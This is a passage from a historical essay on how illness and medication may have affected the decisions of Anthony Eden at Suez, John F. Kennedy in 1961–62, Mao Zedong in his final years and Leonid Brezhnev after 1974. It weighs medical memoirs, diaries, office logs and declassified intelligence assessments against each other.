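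*Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* gives a more dramatic example, quoting Allied descriptions of German troops on methamphetamine as "heavily drugged, fearless and berserk". But these were enemies' impressions of men in combat, and methamphetamine is stronger than the drug in Eden's tablets.

The dose matters a great deal, and nobody knows how many tablets Eden took on any particular day. Owen points out that patients often raise their own dose during a difficult period without telling their doctors. Eden's biographer D. R. Thorpe and the Conservative historian Lexden (2016) cite his medical records in rejecting the story that he was addicted to Benzedrine, another amphetamine. Amphetamine carried little stigma at the time. Pharmacies sold Benzedrine inhalers without prescription from the 1930s to the 1960s, according to *The Therapeutic Potential of Amphetamine-like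 Psychostimulants*. Eden may well have taken a prescribed stimulant every day without being addicted, and it could still have affected him.

### The crisis, July 1956 to January 1957

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the British- and French-controlled company that ran the Suez Canal. Two-thirds of Britain's oil came through the canal. The political dates below come mostly from Hennessy and from Bogdanor's *The Suez Crisis, 1956* (2015).

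| Date | Eden's health | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 27–30 July | Sleeps badly; begins to increase his drugs | The cabinet agrees to use force as a last resort. Its Egypt Committee makes Nasser's fall the immediate aim. |
| August–September | Consults doctors often, at least ten times by the end of October | Two conferences in London seek a settlement while military planning goes on. |
| 5–8 October | In hospital with a fever of 106°F (41°C) | The foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, negotiates with Egypt at the United Nations. |
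| 12–16 October | Less than ten days out of hospital | Britain and Egypt agree six principles for a settlement. On 14 October French envoys bring Eden a secret war plan, and he flies to Paris to discuss it. |
| 22–25 October | Still on the higher doses | British, French and Israeli representatives settle the plan at Sèvres, near Paris. Eden warns the cabinet that others may accuse Britain of collusion. |
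| 29 October–6 November | Under great strain | Israel attacks. Britain and France bomb Egyptian airfields and land troops. The cabinet forces a ceasefire. |
| Late November–14 December | Rests in Jamaica, where the fever returns | Ministers in London organise the withdrawal. |
| 20 December–9 January | Another fever at Christmas | Eden denies to Parliament that he knew Israel would attack. He resigns. |

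Under the French plan, Israel would invade Egypt, and Britain and France would then order both armies away from the canal. Egypt could hardly agree to retreat on its own territory, and its refusal would give the two governments an excuse to invade as peacemakers.

### Whether a healthy Eden would have gone to war

Owen argues that Eden "would not have contemplated such an action if he had been fit and well". The dates give this some support, since the French envoys reached Eden six days after he left hospital, when he was also taking more of both kinds of drug than in the spring. The plan was also unlike his best work. Prospect's *The shadows of Suez* notes that in 1954 he settled a dispute over Trieste and helped set up the Western European Union. That year he also negotiated the withdrawal of British troops from the canal zone. He did all this after the surgery, so the injury alone had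 not ruined his judgment.

But Eden was willing to fight before the October fever. The whole cabinet accepted force as a last resort on 27 July, and several healthy ministers were at least as eager as he was. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, was the first to propose working with Israel, and threatened to resign if Eden did not act. On 24 August the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, warned Eden that if Nasser won, Britain might as well "go out of business".

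Eden already hated Nasser in March 1956, when, as his junior minister Anthony Nutting remembered it, he shouted down the telephone that he wanted Nasser destroyed. Nutting later resigned over Suez, and in another version of his story the word was "murdered", so the exact wording is unreliable, but the anger is consistent with other accounts. Eden had also hinted in 1951, before his operation, that he favoured a tougher line against Iran after it nationalised a British oil company, while the Labour government ruled out force because the United States opposed it.

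Mid-October is the best point in the crisis to look for an effect of illness. Bogdanor holds, against most historians, that until then the military preparations were only contingency plans and the government still hoped for a settlement. The historian Jonathan Pearson also describes a reluctant Eden. These accounts are usually read as a defence of Eden, but they support Owen's argument in one respect. If Eden made the real choice in mid-October, he made it soon after his worst recorded fever of the crisis.

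The politics changed in the same fortnight as Eden's fever, which makes the fever's effect hard to isolate. The Conservative conference demanded international control of the canal so strongly that the leadership dared not risk a vote. Then the French, who had already decided to help Israel, arrived with a ready-made plan. Carlton, in *Leadership and Change*, argues that Eden was prepared to accept a compromise on the six principles, but concluded that Macmillan and other hawks would reject it, resign if they lost and call him an appeaser. Israel might also attack Jordan, which Britain had promised by treaty to defend. Under these pressures, a frightened but healthy politician might have made the same choice.

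Carlton goes further, suggesting that Eden was deliberately moving Britain away from dependence on Washington and towards France. Carlton is usually critical of Eden, and *The premiership of Sir Anthony Eden* (Cook, 2021) describes Carlton's 1981 biography of him as scathing. Carlton's best evidence is that Eden responded warmly in September 1956 when the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, proposed a union of the two countries. Other supporting documents date from December and January, after the United States had humiliated Britain, and may reflect a lesson Eden drew from the failure. Carlton himself accepts that the October agreement may have been partly the improvisation of a desperate leader.

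The cabinet's part in the decision also weakens the medical explanation. In January 1958 The Spectator called it "unfair and ridiculous" to blame Suez on Eden's illness, because his colleagues were collectively responsible. The thesis *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* finds that many senior ministers joined in the collusion. Ministers outside the inner circle heard less. Eden told the cabinet that Israel was preparing to attack and how Britain might respond, but not that anyone had signed an agreement. Hennessy thinks they heard enough to work out that there was one, and that any who remained deceived had largely deceived themselves.

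Illness more plausibly explains how Eden carried out the policy. He left the government's law officers and most of its ambassadors uninformed. New Statesman (2026) reports that Gladwyn Jebb, the ambassador in Paris, later said he had considered resigning. When two officials came back from Sèvres with a signed record, Eden was furious and sent them back to France to have the other copies destroyed. They failed because the Israelis had already taken theirs home. Carr, who had seen the fevers himself, believed that Eden's health had a decisive influence on at least the conduct of his policy.

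Even here, Eden's temperament explains a good deal. He had telephoned Lloyd 30 times over the Christmas weekend of 1955, and according to Hennessy, ministers and officials doubted his temperament long before Suez. Secrecy also had an obvious purpose, since the plan depended on presenting the Americans with an accomplished fact. The most damaging error was to assume that President Dwight Eisenhower would tolerate it, although Eisenhower had repeatedly written to Eden opposing force. Macmillan made the same mistake after meeting Eisenhower in September. He also failed to pass on a Treasury warning that the pound could not withstand a war without American support.

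A healthy Eden with the same views would therefore very likely have prepared for war in July and might well have accepted the French plan in October. Owen's claim that he would not even have contemplated the plan is too strong. A rested Eden might have questioned the assumption about Eisenhower or waited another month for the talks, but his healthy colleagues gave him little encouragement to do either.

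Once the invasion began, the cabinet restrained Eden in a way nobody had restrained Wilson. The United States blocked Britain's access to emergency funds, Macmillan changed sides, and on 6 November ministers forced Eden to stop, although he wanted to take the whole canal. They then ran the withdrawal without him, which New Statesman (2020) takes as a sign of how well senior ministers can manage during a prime minister's long absence. On his return he declared himself "absolutely fit", though Time's *GREAT BRITAIN* reported that he was still very sick. Lexden (2022), in *In defence of Anthony Eden*, draws on Thorpe to deny that he ever cracked up, and stresses his firm performance in the House of Commons. That performance is fair evidence against a collapse, but a stimulant can help a man through a debate without improving his policy.

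### Kennedy's treatment

Kennedy had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little of the hormones that help the body withstand infection, injury and stress. Without replacement steroids he would have died. The right dose restores normal function, but too much can cause elation, irritability and sleeplessness, and too little can cause exhaustion and confusion. Patients need more during an illness or under severe physical strain, so a higher dose is not in itself a sign of abuse.

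*The Medical Ordeals of JFK* (Dallek, 2002) drew on records that the Kennedy family's representatives had long kept closed. Dallek was the first writer to see the medical files for 1953 to 1963, according to *Kennedy's Medical Records Tapped* (Trick, 2002). The Week's *J.F.K.s silent suffering* lists osteoporosis, colitis and chronic diarrhoea among Kennedy's other conditions, and testosterone, painkillers, stimulants, antibiotics and barbiturates among his drugs. Helfgott, a rheumatologist, describes Kennedy's reliance on crutches and injections into painful muscles for his back.

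Kennedy also took drugs outside his official doctors' control. Max Jacobson, a New York physician known as Dr Feelgood, gave him injections containing amphetamine. When Robert Kennedy objected, the president is said to have replied, "I don't care if it's horse piss. It works", a remark repeated in Time's *How Sick Was J.F.K*. In 1993 the psychiatrist Jerrold Post and the political scientist Robert Robins considered the evidence that he used amphetamine in office "highly suggestive" but not proof, as Doctor Zebra notes. Dallek later treated Kennedy's amphetamine use as established. White House records show more than 30 visits by Jacobson up to May 1962, but they don't show what was in each syringe, and many of the details come from Jacobson's memoir.

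### Kennedy in 1961 and in October 1962

Owen's *In Sickness and in Power* includes long case histories of both Eden and Kennedy. Owen contrasts Kennedy's poor performance in 1961 with his success in October 1962 and thinks better medical treatment was part of the reason for the improvement. The comparison is appealing because it looks at the same man at two different times.

In April 1961 Kennedy approved a landing by about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had a urinary infection and acute diarrhoea around that time, according to Dallek. But the plan had begun under Eisenhower, few people outside the Central Intelligence Agency knew enough to criticise it, and its designers were also the ones judging its chances. Kennedy then weakened it by moving the landing site and cancelling an air strike, both to hide the American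 role. The military chiefs, who had no such illnesses, had also let the plan go forward. Jacobson's regular treatment apparently began only in May, so his injections are a poor explanation for the April decision.

The Vienna summit is a better candidate. Kennedy had hurt his back at a tree-planting ceremony in Canada in May, and was in severe pain when he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 3 and 4 June. Jacobson travelled to Europe and, by his own account, gave Kennedy an injection shortly before the first meeting. Kennedy let Khrushchev draw him into an argument about ideology, which his advisers had told him to avoid, and came away shaken. Pain or amphetamine could have made him worse at steering the conversation, but so could inexperience, since he had been president for less than five months and Khrushchev was a practised bully. Even if Kennedy was impaired, it is hard to name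 a decision that this changed, because he conceded nothing important on Berlin, the main issue in dispute.

By October 1962 Kennedy's care was more orderly. Janet Travell, the doctor who had given him frequent painkilling injections, had lost influence after bitter arguments with colleagues, as *In J.F.K. File, Hidden Illness, Pain and Pills* recounts. Another specialist had put him on an exercise programme that strengthened his back, and Jacobson's recorded visits had stopped.

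When Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, he at first leaned towards an air strike. He had advisers argue for competing plans, stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely, and after several days chose a naval blockade. On 27 October, when a missile shot down an American aircraft over Cuba, he did not order the retaliation his advisers had planned. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

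Dallek found that in those weeks Kennedy was taking antibiotics, drugs for his colitis, and more hydrocortisone and testosterone than usual. Dallek judged from the White House tapes that the medicines did not cloud Kennedy's thinking and that he would have been less effective without them. Kennedy took drugs in both years, so simply coming off them can't explain the improvement between the two. The change most relevant to his judgment may have been the end of the amphetamine injections, but nobody has a reliable record of the doses.

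Much else had also changed. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy distrusted confident assurances from the military and the intelligence agencies, and brought his brother and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen into foreign policy meetings to ask awkward questions. In the missile crisis he also had several days to deliberate in secret, with aerial photographs to confirm the basic facts, whereas at Vienna he had to answer Khrushchev face to face. Irving Janis, a psychologist who helped to write the study of 19 crises, attributed the difference between the two Cuban decisions to how the group worked and did not mention the president's medicine.

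The evidence is also uneven, because Kennedy installed recording equipment only in mid-1962. Times Higher Education's *The pain of the political animal* singles out the transcripts of the recordings as one of Dallek's two new bodies of evidence. Historians can follow Kennedy's reasoning sentence by sentence during the missile crisis, but for Vienna they have official notes of the talks and the memories of people who already knew that the meeting had gone badly.

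## Mao Zedong's final years, 1971–1976

Mao Zedong ruled the People's Republic of China from its founding in 1949 until he died on 9 September 1976, aged 82. For roughly the last two years of his life, hardly anyone could understand his speech. During that time, orders issued in his name put Deng Xiaoping in charge of the government, removed him again, and raised Hua Guofeng, a little-known former provincial official, above everyone else. Historians ask how illness and drugs affected Mao's judgment, as they do with Eden and Kennedy, but they also have to ask whether he made these decisions himself.

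In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a mass campaign against officials he accused of abandoning socialism. Hundreds of thousands died by violence or suicide. By the early 1970s two groups were competing for his favour. Moderates around the premier, Zhou Enlai, wanted order and economic growth, and were bringing back officials purged in the campaign. Radicals, among them Mao's wife Jiang Qing and the Shanghai party leader Zhang Chunqiao, owed their careers to the campaign and feared revenge from the returning officials.

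### Heart, lungs and motor nerves

In September 1971 Mao's chosen successor, the defence minister Lin Biao, fled after the discovery of a plot to kill Mao and died in a plane crash in Mongolia. In *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, Frederick Teiwes, a specialist in Chinese elite politics, writes of Mao's "virtual emotional collapse" afterwards. By early 1972 Mao also had a lung infection and congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the body.

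Richard Nixon was due on 21 February, the first American president to visit the People's Republic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medical mystery* says Mao left hospital nine days before they met. But according to the Nixon Foundation's *Mao and Nixon* (2013), his interpreter Tang Wensheng remembered that he had been unconscious that day. She added that Mao sank back under an oxygen mask as soon as the meeting ended. Zhou had kept checking his watch during the meeting because he was worried about Mao's health. The Chinese hid all this from the Americans, and Nixon noticed only that Mao was lively and then very tired.

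According to ChinaFile, doctors diagnosed Mao in July 1974 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He gradually lost the ability to walk, swallow and speak clearly, and attendants fed him by hand and later through a tube. Cataracts had left him nearly blind. A surgeon removed one in the summer of 1975, and Mao's doctor recalled that with new glasses he could read official documents himself, though he refused any more eye examinations. Mao had heart attacks in May, June and September 1976.

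ALS often spares thinking, so Mao's slurred speech is not evidence that his mind had failed. But the diagnosis doesn't support the conclusion of the Inquirer's column, by a kidney specialist, that he was "mentally clear to the end". Up to half of ALS patients show some change in thinking or behaviour, often in executive function, and a minority develop frontotemporal dementia. Failing lungs can also deprive the brain of oxygen, and Mao had long depended on barbiturates.

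Much of the medical detail comes from Mao's physician Li Zhisui, who published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* in 1994 after moving to Illinois. Jenne (2026), in *Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much*, sets out the problems with the book. Li said he had burned his diaries in a panic, and he reconstructed them from memory in the 1980s. His editor, Anne Thurston, found the manuscript fragmentary and rearranged it into a story. The original translator suggested the publisher had pushed for more sensational material. Three of Mao's former staff, including a nurse and another member of the medical team, claimed in a signed rebuttal that Li became Mao's physician only in 1957, three years later than he wrote. Li died four months after publication and could not answer his critics.

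Critics also accuse Li of exaggerating his access, since he places himself close to almost every great event of the period. This matters most for his political claims. Teiwes, who examined the book closely, found only one new piece of political information in its 682 pages, a report that Mao handed the succession to Zhou in January 1972. Li admitted that he had few opportunities to see Mao in October 1975, when Mao was turning against Deng, so his account of the intrigues is largely second-hand. He is a better witness to the illness, because it was his job to follow it and because foreign officials had described the same failing speech and limbs in secret papers almost twenty years before his book came out. Mao's defenders, who had a reputation to protect, objected mostly to the sexual stories.

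### What foreign visitors recorded

The best evidence about Mao's mind is in foreign officials' notes of their conversations with him. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, met him for an hour and forty minutes on 21 October 1975. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mao Zedong and Henry A. Kissinger* (1975), Mao either spoke with great difficulty or wrote on a pad that his nurse held. When he spoke, two women repeated his words back to him before translating them.

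Mao began by asking why Kissinger had come if, as he had told Deng the day before, neither country asked anything of the other. For much of the meeting, Mao argued that the United States ranked China last of five powers and was using it to reach Moscow. When Kissinger disagreed, Mao counted the five on his fingers. He also cited a recent book by a New York Times correspondent and a Senate speech by Barry Goldwater, neither of which Kissinger knew about. Mao could not easily have done this if he had lost the ability to follow an argument or take in new information.

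Some of Mao's facts were out of date. He gave West Germany 50 million people and East Germany 18 million, which was about right for 1950, but West Germany had about 62 million by 1975. Many healthy old people also quote figures they learned in middle age. He was almost certainly being ironic when he said that America had atom bombs and China did not. China had tested its first in 1964, and he discussed its tests with another visitor six months after he said this.

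Mao pointed to his head and told Kissinger that this part was working well, but patients are poor judges of how well their own minds work. His remark that he no longer looked over routine affairs and read only the international news is more useful evidence, because it did not flatter him.

The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Analysis of Secretary Kissinger's Meeting with Chairman Mao, October 21, 1975* (1975) records the American side's assessment. The analysts thought Mao "very sick" but mentally agile, and "clearly incapable of detailed or sustained work". They concluded that he had given Deng a script the day before because the two men's themes matched, but the themes would also have matched if Deng's officials had briefed Mao. The analysts also suspected that the interpreters had smoothed and elaborated his words, and that some cryptic passages might be those of a "somewhat senile man" whose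 mind was briefly wandering. When Mao asked whether Kissinger could help cure his inability to speak clearly, they considered whether he wanted American support against rivals at home, but decided that he was probably making small talk about his health.

In *Talking Paper for President Ford's Meeting with Chairman Mao Ze-dong*, Kissinger told Gerald Ford that Mao was "mentally alert but physically very frail" and that his brief remarks carried great depth. This led Ford to expect profundity, and visitors who expect it can find it in almost any short remark. Kissinger did warn him that the interpreters might "slightly extrapolate" what Mao said.

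Ford's meeting with Mao on 2 December 1975 lasted nearly two hours. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mao Zedong and Gerald R. Ford* (1975), many of Mao's replies are a few words of agreement, which a seriously impaired man could have produced. Two exchanges are more informative. When Huang Zhen, China's envoy in Washington, said he wanted to come home, Mao told him to stay another year or two, and Huang agreed at once. Later Mao proposed driving the Soviet Union out of Angola by working through Zaire. Deng spoke to him in Chinese, then explained that South Africa's part in the war had offended black Africa. Mao accepted this, and when Ford defended the South Africans, Mao replied that the question needed study. He could still revise an opinion, though he needed Deng to supply the relevant fact.

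By spring 1976 Mao was much weaker. Robert Muldoon, the New Zealand prime minister, met him for about fifteen minutes on 30 April. *Meeting between Mr. Muldoon and Mao Zedong at Chairman Mao's Residence* (1976), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, describes a nurse moving him from a "nearly comatose" slump to an upright position for the photographers. He grunted and groaned. The nurse, who also interpreted, sometimes seemed to peer into his throat, then guessed at his meaning and watched for a sign that she was right. If she was wrong, she tried again, and if that failed, he wrote characters while she steadied the pad.

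Mao's intelligible remarks were simple but coherent. He rejected Muldoon's assurance that the will of the people would prevail, and named Russia as the obstacle. He told Muldoon that New Zealand ought to curse China for its nuclear tests, and that the tests would be underground in a few years. He also asked the male interpreter which American university he had attended. The meeting is good evidence that Mao could still recognise a situation and correct a mistranslation, but nobody asked him to do anything as hard as comparing two economic plans, so it doesn't show that he could have done so.

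### How a ruling left the room

Foreign visitors saw only the first links of the chain between Mao and the Chinese state. By late 1975 a domestic ruling usually passed through four steps:

1. A question reached Mao on paper or by word of mouth. While he couldn't see, Zhang Yufeng, a former stewardess on his special train who had become his secretary, read documents to him. From the autumn of 1975 his nephew Mao Yuanxin reported to him on politics in person.
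2. Mao answered. Zhang read his lips and the sounds he made, and repeated the words until he agreed, or he wrote a few characters.
3. Mao Yuanxin wrote down the remarks and took them to the Politburo, the party's top committee, as its liaison with Mao. Wang Hairong and Tang Wensheng, the two women who interpreted for Kissinger, had carried many such messages before him.
4. The Politburo turned the remarks into decisions and circulars, which officials across the country studied and newspapers quoted.

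Mao could correct errors in how others relayed his words, as the New Zealanders saw him do, and in his nephew Mao Yuanxin's notes if someone showed them to him. He couldn't correct omissions in what his staff and relatives told him, because he couldn't know what they had left out. An operation improved his eyesight just before he turned against Deng, which reduced this danger, but he still read only what others gave him. Li believed that Jiang Qing, who had little direct access to her husband by then, sent him messages through Mao Yuanxin and Zhang.

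As Mao's instructions became shorter, they left more room for argument. On 30 April 1976, Hua Guofeng reported to Mao, who wrote him several brief notes. One read, "With you in charge, I am at ease". Hua later used it as proof that Mao had named him as successor, though it may have referred only to the business he had just reported. In another note, Mao told him to act according to past principles. After Mao's death, the radicals' newspapers printed this as "act according to the principles laid down", which sounded like a final testament. Hua objected that they had got three characters wrong. Within days he had arrested Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao and two of their allies. The party called the four of them the Gang of Four.

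Mao's messages still passed through intermediaries on his last night. In *The Death of Mao*, the opening chapter of his memoir, Li recalls that he was in the room discussing the case with Hua when a nurse told him that Zhang said the chairman wanted to see him.

### Zhou's cancer, Deng's fall and the choice of Hua

Doctors found bladder cancer in Zhou Enlai in May 1972. They needed Mao's approval for major treatment of so senior a leader, and by the accounts of Zhou's doctor and his biographer Gao Wenqian, they were told to keep the diagnosis from Zhou and not to operate. Treatment began only in March 1973, and Zhou had his first major operation in June 1974. Gao believes that Mao did not want Zhou to outlive him. Mao also distrusted doctors in his own care, so he may have thought surgery useless. He could still speak for himself in 1972, so his interpreters can't explain the decision. His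 control over other leaders' treatment came from his position, and he would have had it even if he had been healthy.

Zhou's illness left the government without an obvious manager. Deng, whom the radicals had brought down in the Cultural Revolution, reappeared in public in April 1973. By 1975 he was running the government, and that spring and summer, with Mao's support, he led a campaign to end factional fighting on the railways and in local party committees (Dong and Walder 2014). On 3 May Mao addressed the Politburo in person. He raised the divisions among his colleagues and admitted to a mistake of his own over an article by Zhang Chunqiao (translation in *Mao's Talk with Members of the Politburo*, 2021). Ten months after his ALS diagnosis, then, he could still supervise the factions and reconsider something he had approved.

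Teiwes dates the end of Mao's strong support for Deng to October 1975. Mao regarded the Cultural Revolution as 70% correct and wanted the party to adopt that verdict, but Deng would not take charge of drafting it. Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, was telling him that Deng's policies amounted to a rejection of the entire Cultural Revolution.

The nephew's reports were slanted but largely right about Deng, and Mao had reacted the same way when he was healthy. In 1959 he had treated criticism of the Great Leap Forward, his drive for rapid growth, as a personal attack and dismissed his defence minister. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Teiwes compares the two episodes because in both Mao would correct particular excesses but would not let anyone examine the project itself. A healthy Mao with the same beliefs would very likely have turned on Deng too. But he might have done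 so later, or after hearing Deng argue his case at length, which he was in no position to do when he could barely speak.

Zhou died on 8 January 1976. In early April, crowds mourning him in Tiananmen Square turned on the radicals. The China Project's *The Tiananmen protests officially called a 'revolutionary movement'* (2023) presents this as resistance to a leadership whose rifts were widening as Mao's power waned. Mao did not see the protests himself and relied on reports from his nephew, who blamed Deng. On 7 April the Politburo announced, on Mao's proposal, that Deng had lost all his posts but would keep his party membership. Letting him keep it looks like Mao's own decision. Li reports that Wang Dongxing, the head of Mao's bodyguard, thought Jiang Qing wanted Deng executed, and she would have had no reason to leave Deng a way to return to power.

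The selection of Hua is even stronger evidence that the radicals were not making Mao's decisions for him. According to Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, Mao had brought Hua to Beijing from Hunan province in 1971. Marshal Ye Jianying, who had sat on the Politburo with Hua since 1973, admitted that he could not make out Hua's "political color" until the spring of 1976. Hua became acting premier after Zhou's death, and in April he became premier and first vice-chairman of the party. If the radicals had been making the decision, they would presumably have chosen Zhang Chunqiao. Leftist posters had attacked Hua in 1974, and he imprisoned the radicals a month after Mao died.

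### Whether Mao was still in command

Teiwes and Warren Sun argue in *The End of the Maoist Era* that Mao remained dominant to the end, even as his ability to control events declined. They write that his colleagues competed to find out what he wanted and did not try to overrule him. Their book draws on party documents and interviews with participants that became available only decades later.

In March 1976 Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, sent the president a staff analysis, *Peking's Current Political Instability and Its Import for U.S.-PRC Relations* (Scowcroft, 1976). The analysis suggested that radicals and generals had joined forces to block Deng from becoming premier, and that Mao had probably dropped Deng in late January, once it was clear that Deng lacked support in the Politburo. Scowcroft acknowledged in his summary that nobody could tell how far Deng's enemies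 were using Mao and how far Mao was siding with them. On this view Mao was close to what Jerrold Post and Robert Robins call a captive king, an ailing leader dependent on a circle whose own power depends on him.

The dates support Teiwes and Sun's view. If Mao had turned against Deng by the autumn of 1975, Deng's lack of support in January 1976 resulted from Mao's decision rather than causing it. The behaviour of Mao's colleagues also supports this view, since the envoy gave up his wish to come home and the Politburo accepted an obscure premier. The opposite view also suited the party after 1976, because it could blame the Gang of Four for decisions that Mao had made.

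Mao could still make officials obey him, but governing required more than that. He spent much of 1974 and early 1975 away from Beijing and, by his own account, ignored routine business. The American analysts noted in March 1976 that the leadership had been unable to fill three vacancies on the Politburo's Standing Committee, its innermost group. No one had prepared for Mao's death either. Carter (2025), following Li, explains in *The Death of Mao Zedong* that nobody dared to, because planning for it might look disloyal. Illness probably contributed more to this drift than to Deng's fall. Mao could still dismiss a minister by writing a few characters on a pad, but arranging a stable succession would have taken months of talk.

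### What the CIA believed

The US Central Intelligence Agency tried to diagnose foreign leaders from a distance. The agency explained in a 1968 article that a leader's health could critically affect American security, and that it used sources ranging from public information to highly secret reports. But FAS's *CIA on Remote Medical Diagnosis* quotes the agency's admission that it had been entirely unaware of Israeli prime minister Golda Meir's lymphoma, which she had for more than 12 years.

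With Mao, the CIA more often reported illnesses that he didn't have. *The CIA's Analysis into Mao Zedong's Health, Succession, and the Cultural Revolution* (Miller, 2024) lists the reports in declassified files from 1945 to 1976, which include seven strokes, three cases of Parkinson's disease, a throat cancer and two assassinations, but not ALS. By one account, the agency had reported his death more than twenty times since the mid-1950s.

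The CIA's political conclusions were worse than its medical ones. A 1962 study predicted that a serious disorder would soon end Mao's career, although it called its evidence "not impressive". On 14 March 1966 the president's daily briefing said that Mao had probably been incapacitated by a stroke. Within months he had launched the Cultural Revolution and purged his deputy. Some in the CIA thought that a double had made his swim in the Yangtze that summer, and in December the daily briefing still described Lin Biao as the real organiser and Mao as a figurehead.

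Miller mostly blames the agency as an institution. It had almost no secret sources in China and gave its China analysts few resources, so they relied on the Chinese press and on rumours, some from Moscow, which had its own reasons for calling Mao senile. They took his long absences as signs of illness, although he often withdrew to the provinces. Their reasoning was also flawed, because once they believed that Mao was failing, they treated each purge as proof that someone else was acting in his name, and nothing he did could count as evidence of his strength.

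On 31 January 1972 the agency finally questioned long-distance diagnosis in an internal memorandum, and warned that underrating Mao's physical capacity would be a serious mistake. If Tang's memory is right, Mao was unconscious less than two weeks later.

By 1976 the forecasts had improved. A cable of 15 June predicted that Mao would probably die by the end of the year. An August report estimated that he had a few months to live, described him as partly paralysed on the right side, and suggested that interpreters were covering for him under a degree of collective leadership. Mao died on 9 September, within weeks of the August report, though Miller counts its forecast as another error because Mao outlived it. The claim of collective leadership was more doubtful, since Mao had decided the fate of both Deng and Hua only four months earlier.

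## Leonid Brezhnev's decline, 1974–1982

Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union from October 1964 until he died in office on 10 November 1982, aged 75. From late 1974, disease of the arteries in his brain and heavy use of sedatives left him able to work only in bursts. His colleagues in the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, tended to settle matters among themselves and bring him the result to approve, whereas Mao's officials in China had spent his last years trying to find out what he wanted. The Soviet arrangement lasted almost eight years, long enough to compare several decisions made under it.

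### Atherosclerosis and sedatives

Brezhnev probably had his first heart attack in 1952 and had a milder one in 1957. His first neurological symptoms appeared on 25 August 1968, days after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, when he had been working day and night for a week. During a meeting, his speech became slurred and he felt so weak that he had to lie down on the table. His doctors diagnosed a sudden rise in blood pressure.

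The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Détente's Decline and Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979* that Brezhnev developed cerebral atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the brain's arteries by fatty deposits, at the end of the 1960s. According to Zubok, it caused spells of exhaustion after any strain. By then Brezhnev was also taking pills for his nerves and insomnia. Zubok reports that the pills were opiate-based and that overdoses sometimes left Brezhnev comatose and then sluggish. When Henry Kissinger visited Moscow in April 1972, Brezhnev took him on a wild car ride to shake off the grogginess from an overdose.

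The main medical witness is Yevgeny Chazov, who ran the Kremlin's health service and published a memoir in 1992. He recalled that by the first half of 1974 Brezhnev was losing his ability to think analytically and react quickly, and was having breakdowns that nobody could hide any longer.

Brezhnev met President Ford near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons. According to Zubok, he had a seizure after their first conversation, refused his doctors' advice to delay the talks, and collapsed in his train compartment when they ended. Chazov placed the worst attack on the train to Mongolia, after the Americans had left. Brezhnev's bodyguard, Vladimir Medvedev, remembered the same attack as a failure of the blood supply to the brain, during which Brezhnev was not in his right mind. The doctors revived him enough to continue the trip. The Soviet term for his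 condition, a "dynamic disturbance of cerebral circulation", usually meant a temporary shortage of blood to the brain, close to what doctors now call a transient ischaemic attack.

Reports of later strokes conflict. Some accounts date the first to 1975. The historian Roy Medvedev (not the bodyguard) claimed in 1988 that a stroke in January 1976 had left Brezhnev clinically dead until doctors revived him (Los Angeles Times, *Brezhnev Seen as a Puppet in Last Years*). That is hard to reconcile with the party congress Brezhnev got through a few weeks later. Medvedev was also writing while Mikhail Gorbachev's government was attacking Brezhnev's legacy. Dönninghaus and Savin (2021), in *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery*, trace the stories of clinical death to the collapse of late 1974.

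Brezhnev's use of sedatives is better documented than his strokes. Chazov, the doctor responsible for his care, believed that Brezhnev's addiction contributed to the collapse of the country's leadership. Chazov had an interest in blaming the pills, but Brezhnev's own diary supports his account of the dependence. Dönninghaus and Savin quote entries on conversations about sleeping pills with Chazov in March 1978 and with the party official Konstantin Chernenko that December. In January 1982 Brezhnev noted that he had received "little yellow ones" from Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. Zubok writes that Andropov first made a show of intervening, then ignored the problem, and may eventually have helped supply the pills. The diary entries make it more likely that he helped supply them, though they don't record what the tablets contained.

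Either Brezhnev's arteries or the sedatives could account for his slowness and his good and bad days. His bodyguard described him barely moving at his country house and looking brisk, even dashing, in public an hour later. Without tests of his memory and reasoning, nobody can say how much of his decline was permanent brain damage and how much would have lifted if he had stopped taking the pills.

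### What the office records show

Secretaries in Brezhnev's reception room logged his arrivals, visitors and telephone calls from 1965 until the day he died. Dönninghaus and Savin used these logs and his diary to reconstruct how much he worked, and they reject the common view that he had always been lazy. In his first years in power he usually arrived at 8.30 a.m. and left at about 11 p.m., and until the end of 1974 he worked twelve hours or more on most days.

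Brezhnev changed abruptly after Vladivostok. He entered hospital on 26 December 1974 and stayed for nearly six weeks. In February 1975 he went to his offices only seven times. That spring he cancelled his usual meeting with the regional party secretaries, whose loyalty he had cultivated for a decade. During three weeks' holiday in August he spoke on the telephone to only one Politburo member. When the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rang on 7 January 1977, Brezhnev took three days to call back.

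Brezhnev's diary also became emptier. A typical entry from May 1976 records that he rang nobody, went boating and shot three ducks. Honours revived him for a while. After he received a marshal's star that month, he went back to handling routine papers and chairing meetings.

Brezhnev never withdrew completely. In June 1981 his secretaries telephoned provincial party offices on his orders to ask about rain and crops. They called 15 cities in one day, and he rang the Kremlin on a Sunday for the results. Dönninghaus and Savin see this as an effort to keep the state working in a vital area, though collecting weather reports demands little judgment. The logs are excellent evidence of how much Brezhnev worked, because his staff kept them day by day for practical purposes, but they can't show how well he reasoned.

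### How his colleagues compensated

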